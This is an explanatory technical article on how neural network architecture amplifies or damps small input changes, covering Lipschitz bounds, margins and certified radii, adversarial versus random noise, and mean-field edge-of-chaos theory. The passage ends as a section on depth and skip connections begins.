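# How Neural Network Architecture Amplifies or Damps Small Changes in Input

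## What it means for a network to be sensitive to its input

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. It turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness values of a photograph, into another, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Its sensitivity is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. Two photographs that look identical to a person can get very different scores from a network that amplifies small changes, but they get similar scores from one that damps them. Some sensitivity is necessary, since a network with none would give every photograph the same scores. A network's sensitivity depends partly on the values training gives its constants and partly on its architecture, which is fixed before training and consists of the types, number and size of its layers and the connections between them.

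The subject in its present form dates from 2013. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), credits two groups that worked independently. Biggio and colleagues, who approached the subject from computer security, showed that an attacker could get an input past a trained classifier by searching for a suitable small change to it, called a perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers, where the perturbation could be too faint for a person to notice, and named the altered images adversarial examples, a term still used today. As a partial explanation, they calculated, layer by layer, a limit on how much a difference in the input could grow as it passed through the network, and found that the limits were very large.

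Image classifiers are still vulnerable to small changes in their input. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best classifier that Brau and colleagues report gets 74% of test images right under attack, and it was trained on 300 million computer-generated images.

### Layers, weights and activation functions

The smallest working part of a network is a unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a constant (a weight), adds up the products, adds one more constant (the bias) and passes the total through a simple curve, the activation function. The most familiar of these curves is ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a row of units working side by side on the same inputs. With the weights in a matrix $W$, the biases in a vector $b$ and $\rho$ for the activation function, a layer computes

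$$h(x) = \rho(Wx + b).$$

Each layer's output is the next layer's input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of sensitivity, therefore defines a network of $L$ layers as a chain of functions, $f = h^{(L)} \circ \cdots \circ h^{(2)} \circ h^{(1)}$, with the rightmost acting first. Without activation functions, the layers' matrices would multiply out into a single matrix, and the network could do no more than a single layer can.

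Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network does well on a set of examples. They normally don't change after that, so $f$ is a fixed function and we can ask how steep it is.

### Gain, Jacobian and Lipschitz constant

Take an input $x$ and a perturbation $\delta$. The gain is the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change that caused it:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

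The bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared entries. A gain above 1 means amplification and a gain below 1 means damping. The same network can do both, because the gain depends on $x$ and on the direction of $\delta$.

For very small perturbations, the Jacobian $J(x)$ determines the gain in every direction at input $x$. Its entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$, and for small $\delta$ the output change is close to $J(x)\delta$. The Jacobian maps a sphere of perturbations to an ellipsoid. If the sphere has radius 1, the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the singular values of $J(x)$. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm and written $\|J(x)\|$, is the largest gain at $x$ in any direction.

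The Lipschitz constant extends this to perturbations of any size and to every input at once. It is the largest gain the function shows between any two points:

$$L = \sup_{x \neq y} \frac{\|f(x) - f(y)\|}{\|x - y\|}.$$

The local Lipschitz constant is the Lipschitz constant restricted to points within a stated distance of one input. Some papers instead use the term for $\|J(x)\|$ at the single point $x$. The distinction matters because a small Jacobian at one input does not guarantee small Jacobians at nearby inputs. For example, the function $f(x) = \max(0, 100(x-1))$ has slope 0 at $x = 0.99$, and its local constant within a distance of 0.005 is also 0. Within a distance of 0.02, the local constant is 100, because the interval extends past the corner at $x = 1$.

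The Lipschitz constants of a network's individual parts are easy to find. A matrix $W$ has Lipschitz constant $\|W\|$, its largest singular value, and adding a bias doesn't change it. ReLU has constant 1. It never increases a difference between inputs, and it removes differences among negative numbers. The sigmoid, common in older networks, has constant ¼, which Luo and colleagues give as a correction to earlier papers that put it at 1. GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, has constant about 1.13, so it can amplify differences slightly by itself. Attention, the central operation in language models, has no finite global constant in its standard form.

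### Why the gains of the layers do not simply multiply

Suppose the activation functions have constant 1 at most. The first layer can then enlarge a difference by a factor of $\|W_1\|$ at most, the second can enlarge the result by $\|W_2\|$ at most, and so on down the chain, which gives

$$L \le \|W_1\| \times \|W_2\| \times \cdots \times \|W_L\|.$$

Szegedy and colleagues used this kind of layer-by-layer limit. It is always valid but often far too high, and a network small enough to work out by hand shows why.

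Suppose a network has two positive inputs and two layers of two ReLU units each, with no biases. The first layer, $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(2, 0.5)$, doubles the first number and halves the second. The second layer, $W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(0.5, 2)$, does the reverse. Every number stays positive, so ReLU changes nothing. Each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product of the norms is 4. But if the first input rises by 0.1, the change is 0.2 after the first layer and 0.1 after the second. If the second input rises by 0.1, the change is 0.05 after the first layer and 0.1 after the second. The network's true gain is 1 in every direction.

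If the second layer is instead a copy of the first, so that $W_2 = W_1$, the product of the norms is still 4, but a change of 0.1 in the first input now grows to 0.2 and then to 0.4, so the true gain is 4. A change in the second input shrinks to a quarter of its size. Amplification through a chain of layers depends on whether successive layers stretch the same directions. Crossing the connections between these two identical layers, so that the first unit feeds the second and the second feeds the first, is enough to bring the gain back to 1.

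In a real network the stretched directions line up only partly. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) notes that the product of the norms is exact only when each layer's derivative lines up with the next one's. Virmaux and Scaman, in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018), estimated how much misalignment to expect. Each ReLU between two layers either passes a coordinate or blocks it. Suppose the direction that leaves one layer most stretched is unrelated to the direction that the next layer stretches most. Their overlap is then largest when the ReLUs pass exactly the coordinates where the two directions agree in sign, and in a large layer it is $1/\pi$, about 0.32. If every coordinate passed, the overlap would be near zero, so the ReLUs can increase the gain here even though no single ReLU amplifies anything. Five layers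 have four such junctions, so the product of norms would overstate the gain by a factor of $\pi^4$, or nearly 100.

That figure assumes that each layer stretches one direction much more than any other and that layers are independent. Virmaux and Scaman point out that neither assumption holds in a trained network. Measurements still show a large gap. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) computed a layer-by-layer bound for a small image classifier after ordinary training and compared it with the steepest slope that a search could find. The bound was about 40 times higher, though the true excess could be somewhat smaller because the search may have missed the steepest place. Computing the exact constant is infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers have developed many methods for tightening the bound. For long chains of layers, theorists often prefer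 to use the Lyapunov exponent, which is an average growth rate per layer.

### Margin and certified radius

A classifier turns its scores into a decision by picking the highest. What matters for the decision is then how much the scores move compared with the lead of the winner. That lead is the margin. With $F_c$ the score of the chosen class $c$,

$$m(x) = F_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} F_j(x).$$

Margin and Lipschitz constant together give a distance within which the decision cannot change. The proof, which follows Tsuzuku and colleagues, is short. Let $\Delta = F(x+\delta) - F(x)$ be the change in the scores. By the definition of the Lipschitz constant its length is at most $L\|\delta\|$. Against any rival class $j$, the winner's lead after the perturbation is

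$$F_c(x+\delta) - F_j(x+\delta) \ge m(x) - |\Delta_c| - |\Delta_j|.$$

The worst case has the winner falling while the rival rises. Two numbers whose squares add up to at most $L^2\|\delta\|^2$ can have absolute values adding up to at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|$, and they reach that total when the change splits equally between them. So the lead stays positive as long as

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

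The right-hand side is the certified radius. If the margin is 1.5 and the Lipschitz constant is 25, the radius is $1.5 / (1.414 \times 25)$, or about 0.042. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which gives 3,072 values, each scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. A change of size 0.042 made to a single value would shift it by about 11 of the 255 brightness steps used in image files. A change of the same size spread evenly over all the values would shift each one by about a fifth of a step.

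The factor $\sqrt{2}$ comes from using Euclidean length. If we instead measure a perturbation by the largest change to any single value, and define the Lipschitz constant the same way, every score can move by the full amount at once, and the factor becomes 2.

An upper bound on $L$ can replace the exact constant and the guarantee still holds, but the certified radius is smaller, sometimes much smaller. For the classifier whose bound was 40 times too high, the median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation that an actual attack needed was 0.97, about 80 times larger. Most of that gap comes from the loose bound. A factor of roughly 2 remains even when the radius is computed from the local slopes that the search found near each image, because the margin need not fall at its steepest rate all the way to the boundary.

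A large margin is weak evidence of robustness if the network's Lipschitz constant is unknown. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two classifiers. For an ordinary ResNet-56 (a widely used design with 56 layers), the margin at the image is 10.2, but it drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. That slope of roughly 146 implies, by the inequality above, a Lipschitz constant of at least 100. The other classifier is a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output can never change by more than its input does. Its margin at the same image is only 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's, but this gives it a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times the distance at which the ResNet's margin reaches zero.

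Within a single network, an input's margin helps indicate how sensitive the network is to noise in that input. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017), Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky added the same level of random noise to the CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins and to images with high margins. The noise flipped 5.86% of the labels in the low-margin group and 0.04% in the high-margin group.

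A certificate guarantees that the network's label stays the same within the radius, not that the label is correct. If the network labels an image of a cat as a dog, it will label every image within the radius as a dog.

### Random, adversarial and natural perturbations

For geometric reasons, a network can be very steady under random noise but fragile under a perturbation of the same size chosen to change its output. "Robustness to noise" is therefore not a single property, though people often speak of it as one.

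The simplest classifier computes $w \cdot x + b$ and decides by the sign. An adversarial perturbation flips the decision by the shortest route, which is straight along $w$. A random perturbation spreads its length over all $d$ input dimensions, so only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of it points along $w$, and it has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times longer to flip the decision. The constants in a theorem from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) give a factor between 17 and 59 for 3,072 input dimensions and a tolerated flip rate of 1%. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) analyses an intermediate case called semi-random noise, a worst-case perturbation confined to a randomly chosen subspace, and covers nonlinear classifiers too. In the linear case, $k$ free dimensions reduce the factor to about $\sqrt{d/k}$, so an attacker who controls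 12 random directions out of 3,072 needs a perturbation about 16 times the minimum, compared with 55 times for pure noise.

The Jacobian expresses the same split for any network. The worst-case gain for small perturbations is its largest singular value. The typical gain for a random direction is the root mean square over all input dimensions,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots + \sigma_d^2}{d}},$$

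where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values, with zeros for any dimension that has no effect. Suppose a network stretches one direction fourfold and shrinks the other 3,071 to a quarter. The worst-case gain is 4 and the typical gain is 0.26. Such a network damps noise and amplifies attacks, and no contradiction is involved.

Tests with random noise therefore measure only part of a network's sensitivity. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) propose one such measure, which requires no knowledge of the network's internals. They repeatedly add Gaussian noise of a given strength to the input and report the smallest error level that the network stays under in 95% of trials. This is close to the right measure for a sensor with electronic noise. It can't be relied on to reveal a single direction among several thousand in which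 a small change causes a large error, because random sampling will almost never hit that direction.

Natural changes such as blur, rain or glare are not chosen to do harm, but they are not random either. Blur, for example, replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, so the change is concentrated along edges and depends on the content of the picture. Natural changes also tend to be large. Raising every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.02, a barely visible brightening, moves the input by $0.02 \times \sqrt{3072}$, about 1.1, or 26 times the certified radius of 0.042 computed above. The Lipschitz constant limits the effect of such a change too, but at that distance the limit is usually too weak to guarantee that the decision stays the same. How well a network handles blur or rain therefore mostly has to be measured directly, and a good result does not imply robustness to adversarial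 perturbations. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, checks a proposed robustness score separately against errors from corrupted images and errors from attacks.

### Sensitivity to inputs and sensitivity to weights

A network can be much more sensitive to changes in its weights than to changes in its input, or the reverse. A raindrop on a camera lens changes the input, while rounding the stored weights to fewer digits, a common way to save memory, changes the network itself. For example, a single unit without bias or activation function computes $wx$, so its gain is $w$ with respect to the input and $x$ with respect to the weight. With $w = 0.1$ and $x = 100$, a change of 1 in the input moves the output by 0.1, and a change of 1 in the weight moves it by 100.

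Bounds exist for weights too, and they have the same habit of multiplying through the layers. One in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) covers networks whose inputs lie between −1 and 1. If no weight or bias changes by more than $\eta$, the output changes by at most

$$(2CBd)^{L}\, n\, \eta,$$

where $L$ is now the number of hidden layers (those before the output layer), $d$ the width of the widest layer, $n$ the number of weights and biases, $B$ a limit on their size and $C$ the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, with $B$ and $C$ at least 1. For ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten ReLU units, one output and no weight or bias above 1 in size, shifting everything by 0.001 gives a bound of 92. Direct calculation for a network that small puts the worst case at about 3.3.

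Delattre (2025), in *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning*, controls sensitivity to the input by constraining the network's Lipschitz constant, and controls sensitivity to the weights by penalising sharp curvature in the loss function, which measures the error that training tries to reduce.

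## How a small difference grows or shrinks from layer to layer

Each layer of a network stretches or shrinks the difference between two inputs, and these effects compound. Over fifty layers, a factor of 1.05 per layer multiplies the length of the difference by about 11, while a factor of 0.95 reduces it to about a thirteenth of its original length.

Physicists have long studied this kind of compounding in systems that change step by step under a rule, such as models of the weather, where two almost identical starting states can drift apart exponentially. A network fits the same description if we let the layer number play the part of time. The Lyapunov exponent is the rate of the drift. For a very small difference that enters with length $\|\delta_0\|$ and has length $\|\delta_k\|$ after $k$ layers, it is

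$$\lambda = \frac{1}{k} \ln \frac{\|\delta_k\|}{\|\delta_0\|},$$

so the gain over the $k$ layers is $e^{\lambda k}$. A positive exponent means that the difference grows and a negative one that it dies out. The usual definition lets $k$ go to infinity. A network has a fixed and fairly small number of layers, so, as the review *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out, only the exponent over a finite number of steps makes sense for it.

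### The mean-field theory of random networks

The gain of a particular chain of matrices is hard to predict without multiplying them out. It is much easier to predict when the matrices are large and random, as they are in every network before training. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, analyzed random networks in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. Each layer has $N$ units. The weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, and the biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$. Dividing by $N$ keeps the sum over a unit's $N$ inputs from growing with the width of the layer.

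Their method, mean-field theory, comes from physics and replaces the influence of many individual units by its average. The total that a unit computes before applying its activation function is a sum of many independent random terms, so in a wide layer the totals follow a bell curve with mean zero. One number describes that curve, its variance $q$, which is also the average squared size of the signal. With $\zeta$ for a random number from the standard bell curve and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over it, the variance changes from layer to layer according to the variance map

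$$q_{\ell+1} = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(\sqrt{q_\ell}\,\zeta)^2\big] + \sigma_b^2.$$

For tanh, an S-shaped activation function that runs from −1 to 1, applying this map repeatedly soon converges to a fixed value $q^*$, often within four layers.

Now take two inputs that are almost the same. Suppose that in some layer the total of unit $j$ is $u_j$ for one input and $u_j + \delta_j$ for the other. The activation function turns the difference $\delta_j$ into $\rho'(u_j)\,\delta_j$, where $\rho'$ is its slope. In the next layer, the totals of unit $i$ then differ by

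$$\sum_j W_{ij}\, \rho'(u_j)\, \delta_j.$$

The bias has dropped out, because it adds the same amount for both inputs. Since the weights are independent with variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, the average square of this sum is $\sigma_w^2$ times the average of $\rho'(u_j)^2\delta_j^2$ over the units. In a wide layer that average splits into the mean squared slope times the mean squared difference. Each layer therefore multiplies the squared length of the difference by

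$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\rho'(\sqrt{q^*}\,\zeta)^2\big].$$

The length itself is multiplied by $\sqrt{\chi}$ at each layer, so the Lyapunov exponent is $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\chi$. The formula depends on two things a designer chooses, the scale of the starting weights and the slope of the activation function, and it depends on the weights only through their variance.

### Ordered and chaotic phases

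When $\chi$ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase. Small differences shrink, and any two inputs end up with nearly the same signal if the network is deep enough. When $\chi$ is above 1, it is in the chaotic phase, where inputs that start almost identical move apart. The boundary $\chi = 1$ is called the edge of chaos.

For tanh, the boundary between growing and shrinking differences depends on the variances of both the weights and the biases. Without biases, it lies at $\sigma_w^2 = 1$. Biases are the same for every input, so they make signals more alike, and the weights must be larger to keep inputs apart. For $\sigma_b = 0.3$, Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, put the boundary at $\sigma_w \approx 1.396$, a weight variance of about 1.95.

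Very large weights make a tanh network more sensitive, even though they push most units onto the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is almost zero. The fraction of units that stay on the steep part falls only like $1/\sigma_w$, while the prefactor in $\chi$ rises like $\sigma_w^2$, so $\chi$ grows roughly in proportion to $\sigma_w$. The few unsaturated units have large outgoing weights and transmit the whole difference to the next layer.

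The growth eventually stops because tanh keeps the signal at a fixed size. Poole and colleagues track the difference using the correlation between the two signals, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. In the chaotic phase, the correlation falls from near 1 and settles at a lower value, which is 0 when the weights are very large. In their simulations with 1,000 units per layer, correlations took about 20 layers to settle. Many networks have fewer layers than that or only a few more, hence the phrase "transient chaos" in the paper's title.

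"Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos" (Poole et al., 2016) treats the chaotic phase mainly as a source of expressive power. When a circle of inputs was passed through random tanh networks, the chaotic networks bent it into a tangled curve whose total curvature grew exponentially with depth. Adding width did not produce this growth. A function that bends this much can separate inputs that a shallow network cannot, but the same bending makes it sensitive to small changes in its input.

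### ReLU networks amplify without chaos

ReLU has slope 1 for positive totals and 0 for negative ones. Half the totals are positive, so the average in the formula is 1/2 and $\chi = \sigma_w^2/2$, whatever the size of the signal.

When the weights' variance $\sigma_w^2$ is 10% above 2, at 2.2, $\chi$ is 1.1 and fifty layers multiply a small difference by $1.1^{25}$, or about 10.8. When it is 10% below 2, at 1.8, $\chi$ is 0.9 and the factor is $0.9^{25}$, or about 0.07.

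Those factors are misleading, though, if the network has no biases. The variance map for ReLU is then $q_{\ell+1} = (\sigma_w^2/2)\, q_\ell$, so the signal grows by the same factor as the difference. A difference that is 1% of the signal at the first layer is still about 1% of it at the fiftieth. Multiplying every weight in such a network by a positive constant also multiplies all the scores, at every input, by one common factor, so the highest score stays the highest. The margin and the Lipschitz constant grow by the same factor, so the certified radius stays the same, and even an eleven-fold gain obtained this way makes the classifier no more fragile.

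Biases introduce a fixed scale, which creates an ordered phase when $\chi$ is below 1. In this phase, the part of the signal that depends on the input fades while each layer adds new bias, until the signal is almost entirely bias and different inputs look alike. If $\chi$ is above 1, the signal outgrows the biases without limit, and the network behaves more and more like one without biases. In a ReLU network, the signal and a small difference between inputs both keep a constant size only at $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, $\sigma_b = 0$.

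Tanh behaves differently because its outputs are bounded. The signal stays at $q^*$, so a growing difference also grows relative to the signal. At $\chi = 1.1$, a difference of 0.1% of the signal grows to about 1% after 50 layers, and at that rate it would be as large as the signal after about 145 layers.

### Why deep networks train best near the edge

The scale of the starting weights matters in practice because training sends information through the network in both directions. Signals go forward from the input, and gradients, which are used to adjust each weight, go backward from the error at the output. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same $\chi$ governs both, with the squared size of the gradient changing by a factor of $\chi$ for every layer it moves back. In a network of 240 layers, the depth at which the paper checked this,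 $\chi = 0.9$ shrinks the gradient about 300,000-fold by the first layer, so the early layers barely learn. With $\chi = 1.1$, the gradient grows about 90,000-fold, and the early layers' weights change erratically.

Their derivation treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, which they are not. This approximation is harmless for the size of the gradient. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, shows that if the gradient has a random direction at the output, its squared length has exactly the same distribution over random networks as that of a small difference going forward, at any width.

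The way signals change on the forward pass limits how deep a trainable network can be. Schoenholz and colleagues define a depth scale $\xi$, the number of layers over which the gap between the correlation of two signals and its final value shrinks to $1/e$ of its size. In the ordered phase $\xi = -1/\ln\chi$, so it is about 9.5 layers at $\chi = 0.9$ and 99.5 layers at $\chi = 0.99$, and it becomes infinite at the edge. They trained tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers, with starting weight variances between 1 and 4, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Networks were trainable up to a depth of about $6\xi$, which is 57 layers at $\chi = 0.9$ and nearly 600 at $\chi = 0.99$. The limit was the same for both data sets and did not depend on the length of training or on which of two optimisation methods they used. They could not explain the factor of six. Over $6\xi$ layers,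 the gap shrinks to about 1/400 of its starting size.

The theory also explains why dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units, limits the depth of trainable networks whatever the scale of their weights. Two copies of one input lose different units, so they differ after a single layer and their correlation cannot stay at 1. As a result, no weight variance gives an infinite depth scale. With only 1% of the units switched off, the deepest networks that Schoenholz and colleagues could train had about 100 layers.

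Starting exactly at the edge is not enough either. $\chi = 1$ preserves only very small differences, and the curvature of tanh still compresses larger ones. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 minus the correlation of two signals, then at the edge, to a good approximation for small $\varepsilon$,

$$\varepsilon_k = \frac{\varepsilon_0}{1 + \kappa\, \varepsilon_0\, k},$$

where $\kappa$ depends on where along the edge the network sits. Tamai and colleagues give $\kappa \approx 0.233$ for tanh at $\sigma_b = 0.3$. Two pairs of inputs that start at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ arrive after 300 layers at 0.0133 and 0.0125. One pair was twice as far apart as the other, and 300 layers later that fact has almost disappeared.

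Tamai and colleagues conclude that the product of $\kappa$ and the depth has to lie in a middle range. They calculate that, in infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent, training is slow, as in the ordered phase, if the product is too small, and the output for a new input barely depends on that input if the product is too large. The range they can derive spans more than a factor of 100, so the result is more useful for avoiding extreme values than for choosing a specific one.

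### Crossing the edge by changing the activation function

The weight scale is the usual control, but the activation function can also move a network between order and chaos. In *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, Lesser and Chowdhury (2026) do this by randomly assigning each unit a fixed activation function, either Swish with probability $p$ or tanh otherwise. Swish, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, is a smooth relative of ReLU.

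There are no biases, and they set the weight variance so that an extremely weak signal keeps its size. Everything then depends on the next term. For a signal of small variance $q$, the average squared output of a tanh unit is $q - 2q^2$, and that of a Swish unit is $\tfrac{1}{4}q + \tfrac{3}{16}q^2$. Tanh alone slowly squeezes the signal towards zero with depth, and Swish alone inflates it. The two effects cancel when

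$$\tfrac{3}{16}\,p = 2\,(1-p),$$

which gives $p = 32/35$, about 0.91. At that mixture the signal keeps its size from layer to layer, as it does in a ReLU network at $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, although every unit is smooth.

In simulations with 500 units per layer, 20 layers and inputs of variance 1, the balance was at $p \approx 0.83$. With inputs of variance 0.05 it moved to about 0.89, closer to the value calculated for weak signals, as expected. The Lyapunov exponent, measured directly by following a small difference through the layers and resetting its length after each one, was negative when tanh dominated, positive when Swish did, and crossed zero at the same mixture.

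This balance is impossible with ReLU, because its squared output is exactly proportional to $q$ and has no second term to offset the shrinkage from tanh. Mixing even a little tanh into a ReLU network therefore pushes the signal towards fading.

Lesser and Chowdhury also report a benefit for training, but the evidence for it is weaker. Their networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, did best at an intermediate mixture, which was near 0.83 for MNIST and further from that value for Fashion-MNIST. Those networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units. By the paper's own argument, such a shallow network gains little from being at the edge, because a small growth or decay per layer has too few layers over which to accumulate. The advantage may come simply from having two kinds of unit.

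### Layers of finite width

Mean-field theory is exact only for infinitely wide layers. In a real layer, the average squared slope is taken over a limited number of units, so the growth factor varies randomly around $\chi$ from layer to layer. This variation makes the squared difference in a typical network smaller than the mean over many networks. Suppose each layer multiplies the squared difference by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The total growth factor averages 1 over many networks, but a typical network has about as many 1.1s as 0.9s, and each pair multiplies the squared difference by $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$. The average stays at 1 because a few networks have a surplus of 1.1s.

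Caesar calculates the size of this effect. In a typical network of width $N$, the logarithm of the squared difference changes per layer by

$$\ln\chi + \frac{a}{N},$$

where $a$ is always negative. It is −2.5 for ReLU and about −1.68 for tanh with a bias variance of 0.05. Take a ReLU network with 100 units per layer and $\chi$ exactly 1. After 50 layers the typical squared difference is down to $e^{-1.25}$ of its starting value, and the difference itself to about 54%. With 1,000 units it keeps 94%. To hold the typical difference steady at width 100, the weight variance has to be about 2.05 instead of 2.

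For tanh at that bias variance, the edge moves up by about $7.9/N$. At width 64 the formula gives a shift of 0.12, and Caesar's simulations gave 0.14. Initializing the weights as random rotations instead of independent random numbers makes the shift about four times smaller, because a rotation preserves the length of every vector, so only the activation function causes fluctuations.

Researchers had disagreed about whether the edge moves. Calculations of averages over many networks found no shift to first order in $1/N$, while simulations found one. Caesar's explanation is that at the mean-field edge the typical difference shrinks while the average difference grows, because rare networks with large growth dominate the average. The typical case is the relevant one for someone training a single network.

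Deeper networks need wider layers for the infinite-width theory to hold. Tamai and colleagues found that the exponent of a tanh network was negative at every weight scale when the layers were very narrow, so such a network had no chaotic phase. At width 50 the exponent was close to its infinite-width value, but even a small error per layer adds up with depth. In Caesar's tanh networks of width 64, starting at the mean-field edge, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was only 0.08 of its value at the output. At the corrected edge it was 0.83. As a rule of thumb, Tamai and colleagues recommend a width of at least $\mu$ times the depth. Their fit gives $\mu \approx 0.66$ for tanh at $\sigma_b = 0.3$, or 66 units for 100 layers.

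Caesar turned the correction into a rule for choosing the starting weights. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at width 64, this rule did slightly better than the standard rules at their usual settings in shallow networks, and much better in deep networks, where most of the standard rules failed.

### The direction of greatest growth

The exponent $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\chi$ describes a difference in a random direction. An adversarial perturbation uses the most favourable direction, and there $\chi = 1$ does not mean a gain of 1. The gap is easiest to see without activation functions. For very wide layers of random weights at $\chi = 1$, random-matrix theory gives the largest gain over $k$ layers as

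$$\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)^{k+1}}{k^k}},$$

which is 2 for one layer and about 11.7 for fifty, while the typical gain stays at 1. Multiplying the spectral norms of the fifty layers would have given $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$. The worst-case gain grows with depth, but only about as fast as the square root of the depth. Its rate per layer goes to zero, so an exponent taken over infinitely many layers would miss it altogether.

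A positive exponent calculated from the largest singular value of the Jacobian does not by itself establish that a network is chaotic. By this measure, a fifty-layer random linear network exactly at the edge of chaos has an exponent of $\ln(11.7)/50$, about 0.05. Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, found a positive exponent in all 80 trained image classifiers they examined and concluded that all of them operate on the chaotic side, which the positive values alone do not establish.

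### What training does to the exponent

In the mean-field theory, one exponent applies to every input. Training breaks this uniformity because a classifier must change its output quickly near some inputs. *Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents of Deep Neural Networks* (Storm, Linander and colleagues, 2024) maps these regions by computing the exponent of the largest singular value separately for each input.

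Their first test used 40,000 points in a plane, and the task was to tell points inside a circle from points outside it. They trained tanh networks of various widths and depths to at least 98% accuracy. In narrow, deep networks, the exponent formed a sharp ridge along the circle, with low values on either side. The direction of greatest stretching ran across the ridge. A small step over the circle changed the output a great deal, while the networks damped the same step elsewhere.

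Adding layers sharpened the contrast because it damped differences further away from the boundary, while the total gain at the ridge levelled off. The gain needed at the ridge depends on the spacing of the data, not on depth. If two neighbouring points on opposite sides of the boundary are 0.02 apart, and the network has to output −1 for one and 1 for the other, the gain must reach at least 100 somewhere between them. Ten layers need an exponent of 0.46 per layer to reach that gain, and fifty layers need 0.09.

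The ridges faded as the layers became wider. A very wide network can separate the classes with hidden weights that hardly move from their random starting values, and its exponent is then nearly the same at every input, as in mean-field theory. The width at which this happens grows exponentially with depth, so in deep networks the exponent may become nearly uniform only when the layers are far wider than anyone builds.

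Storm and colleagues repeated the analysis on MNIST with a network of 16 hidden layers of 20 units, which reached 98.88% accuracy. The exponents were very small or negative near the centres of the digit clusters and large between clusters. Images with larger exponents were also misclassified more often. When they altered a 9 step by step until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent rose as the image approached the boundary and fell again beyond it. The direction of this attack correlated with the direction of greatest stretching. They suggest that the fading of the ridges may explain why wider networks resist attacks better. This is still a conjecture, and their finding that the average exponent on MNIST became positive as width grew complicates it.

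The starting weight scale has surprisingly little effect on a network's sensitivity after training, provided that training works at all. In an earlier version of the paper, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) started networks of 8 layers and 50 units slightly below the edge, on it and slightly above it. After training, all three had exponents spread around zero. A random network's $\chi$ is therefore a poor guide to its sensitivity after training, even though it determines whether a deep network can be trained.

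However, training does not always bring the exponent close to zero. In *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, Vock and Meisel (2026) trained networks with nine hidden layers of 1,000 tanh units each on MNIST, and the exponent climbed steadily above zero. The greater width may explain the difference from the 50-unit networks, since Storm and colleagues also saw the average rise with width, but nobody has run the two set-ups side by side.

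Vock and Meisel mainly wanted to see whether a network could reach the edge without anyone computing $\chi$ or a Jacobian. In physics, a system that drifts to such a transition by itself shows self-organised criticality. Their rule measures how much each unit's output varies over a batch of images. If it varies more than the input pixels do on average, the rule weakens some of the unit's incoming weights by a fixed step. If it varies less, the rule strengthens them. The rule uses no labels and no information about the rest of the network.

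The first test of the weight-adjustment method used no other training. The networks had nine hidden layers of 1,600 units, and their starting weights differed eightfold in scale, so some networks strongly damped small differences and others strongly amplified them. Each step checked half of the units and changed 1% of their incoming weights by 0.001. After 20 passes through the MNIST images, every network had an exponent close to zero and nearly the same average weight size.

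They then alternated the rule with ordinary training, using five step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.001. Larger steps held the exponent closer to zero and gave lower accuracy. Ordinary training alone was the most accurate and drifted furthest into the amplifying regime. The rule's changes to the weights partly opposed those made by training.

In their 2025 paper, the two had reported the opposite for a different method, which added a penalty to the training loss that grew with the square of the distance between the exponent and a target. Accuracy on MNIST rose for all four ways of choosing the starting weights and was highest with a target of zero. The penalty and the classification error both affect each weight update in that method, whereas the local rule does not use the classification error. An exponent near zero can accompany better or worse accuracy, depending on the method used to reach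 it.

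## Depth, width and skip connections

If every layer stretched small differences by the same factor, a network's sensitivity would grow exponentially with depth. *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) reports the most direct early test of this idea, on image classifiers with 2 to 152 layers.

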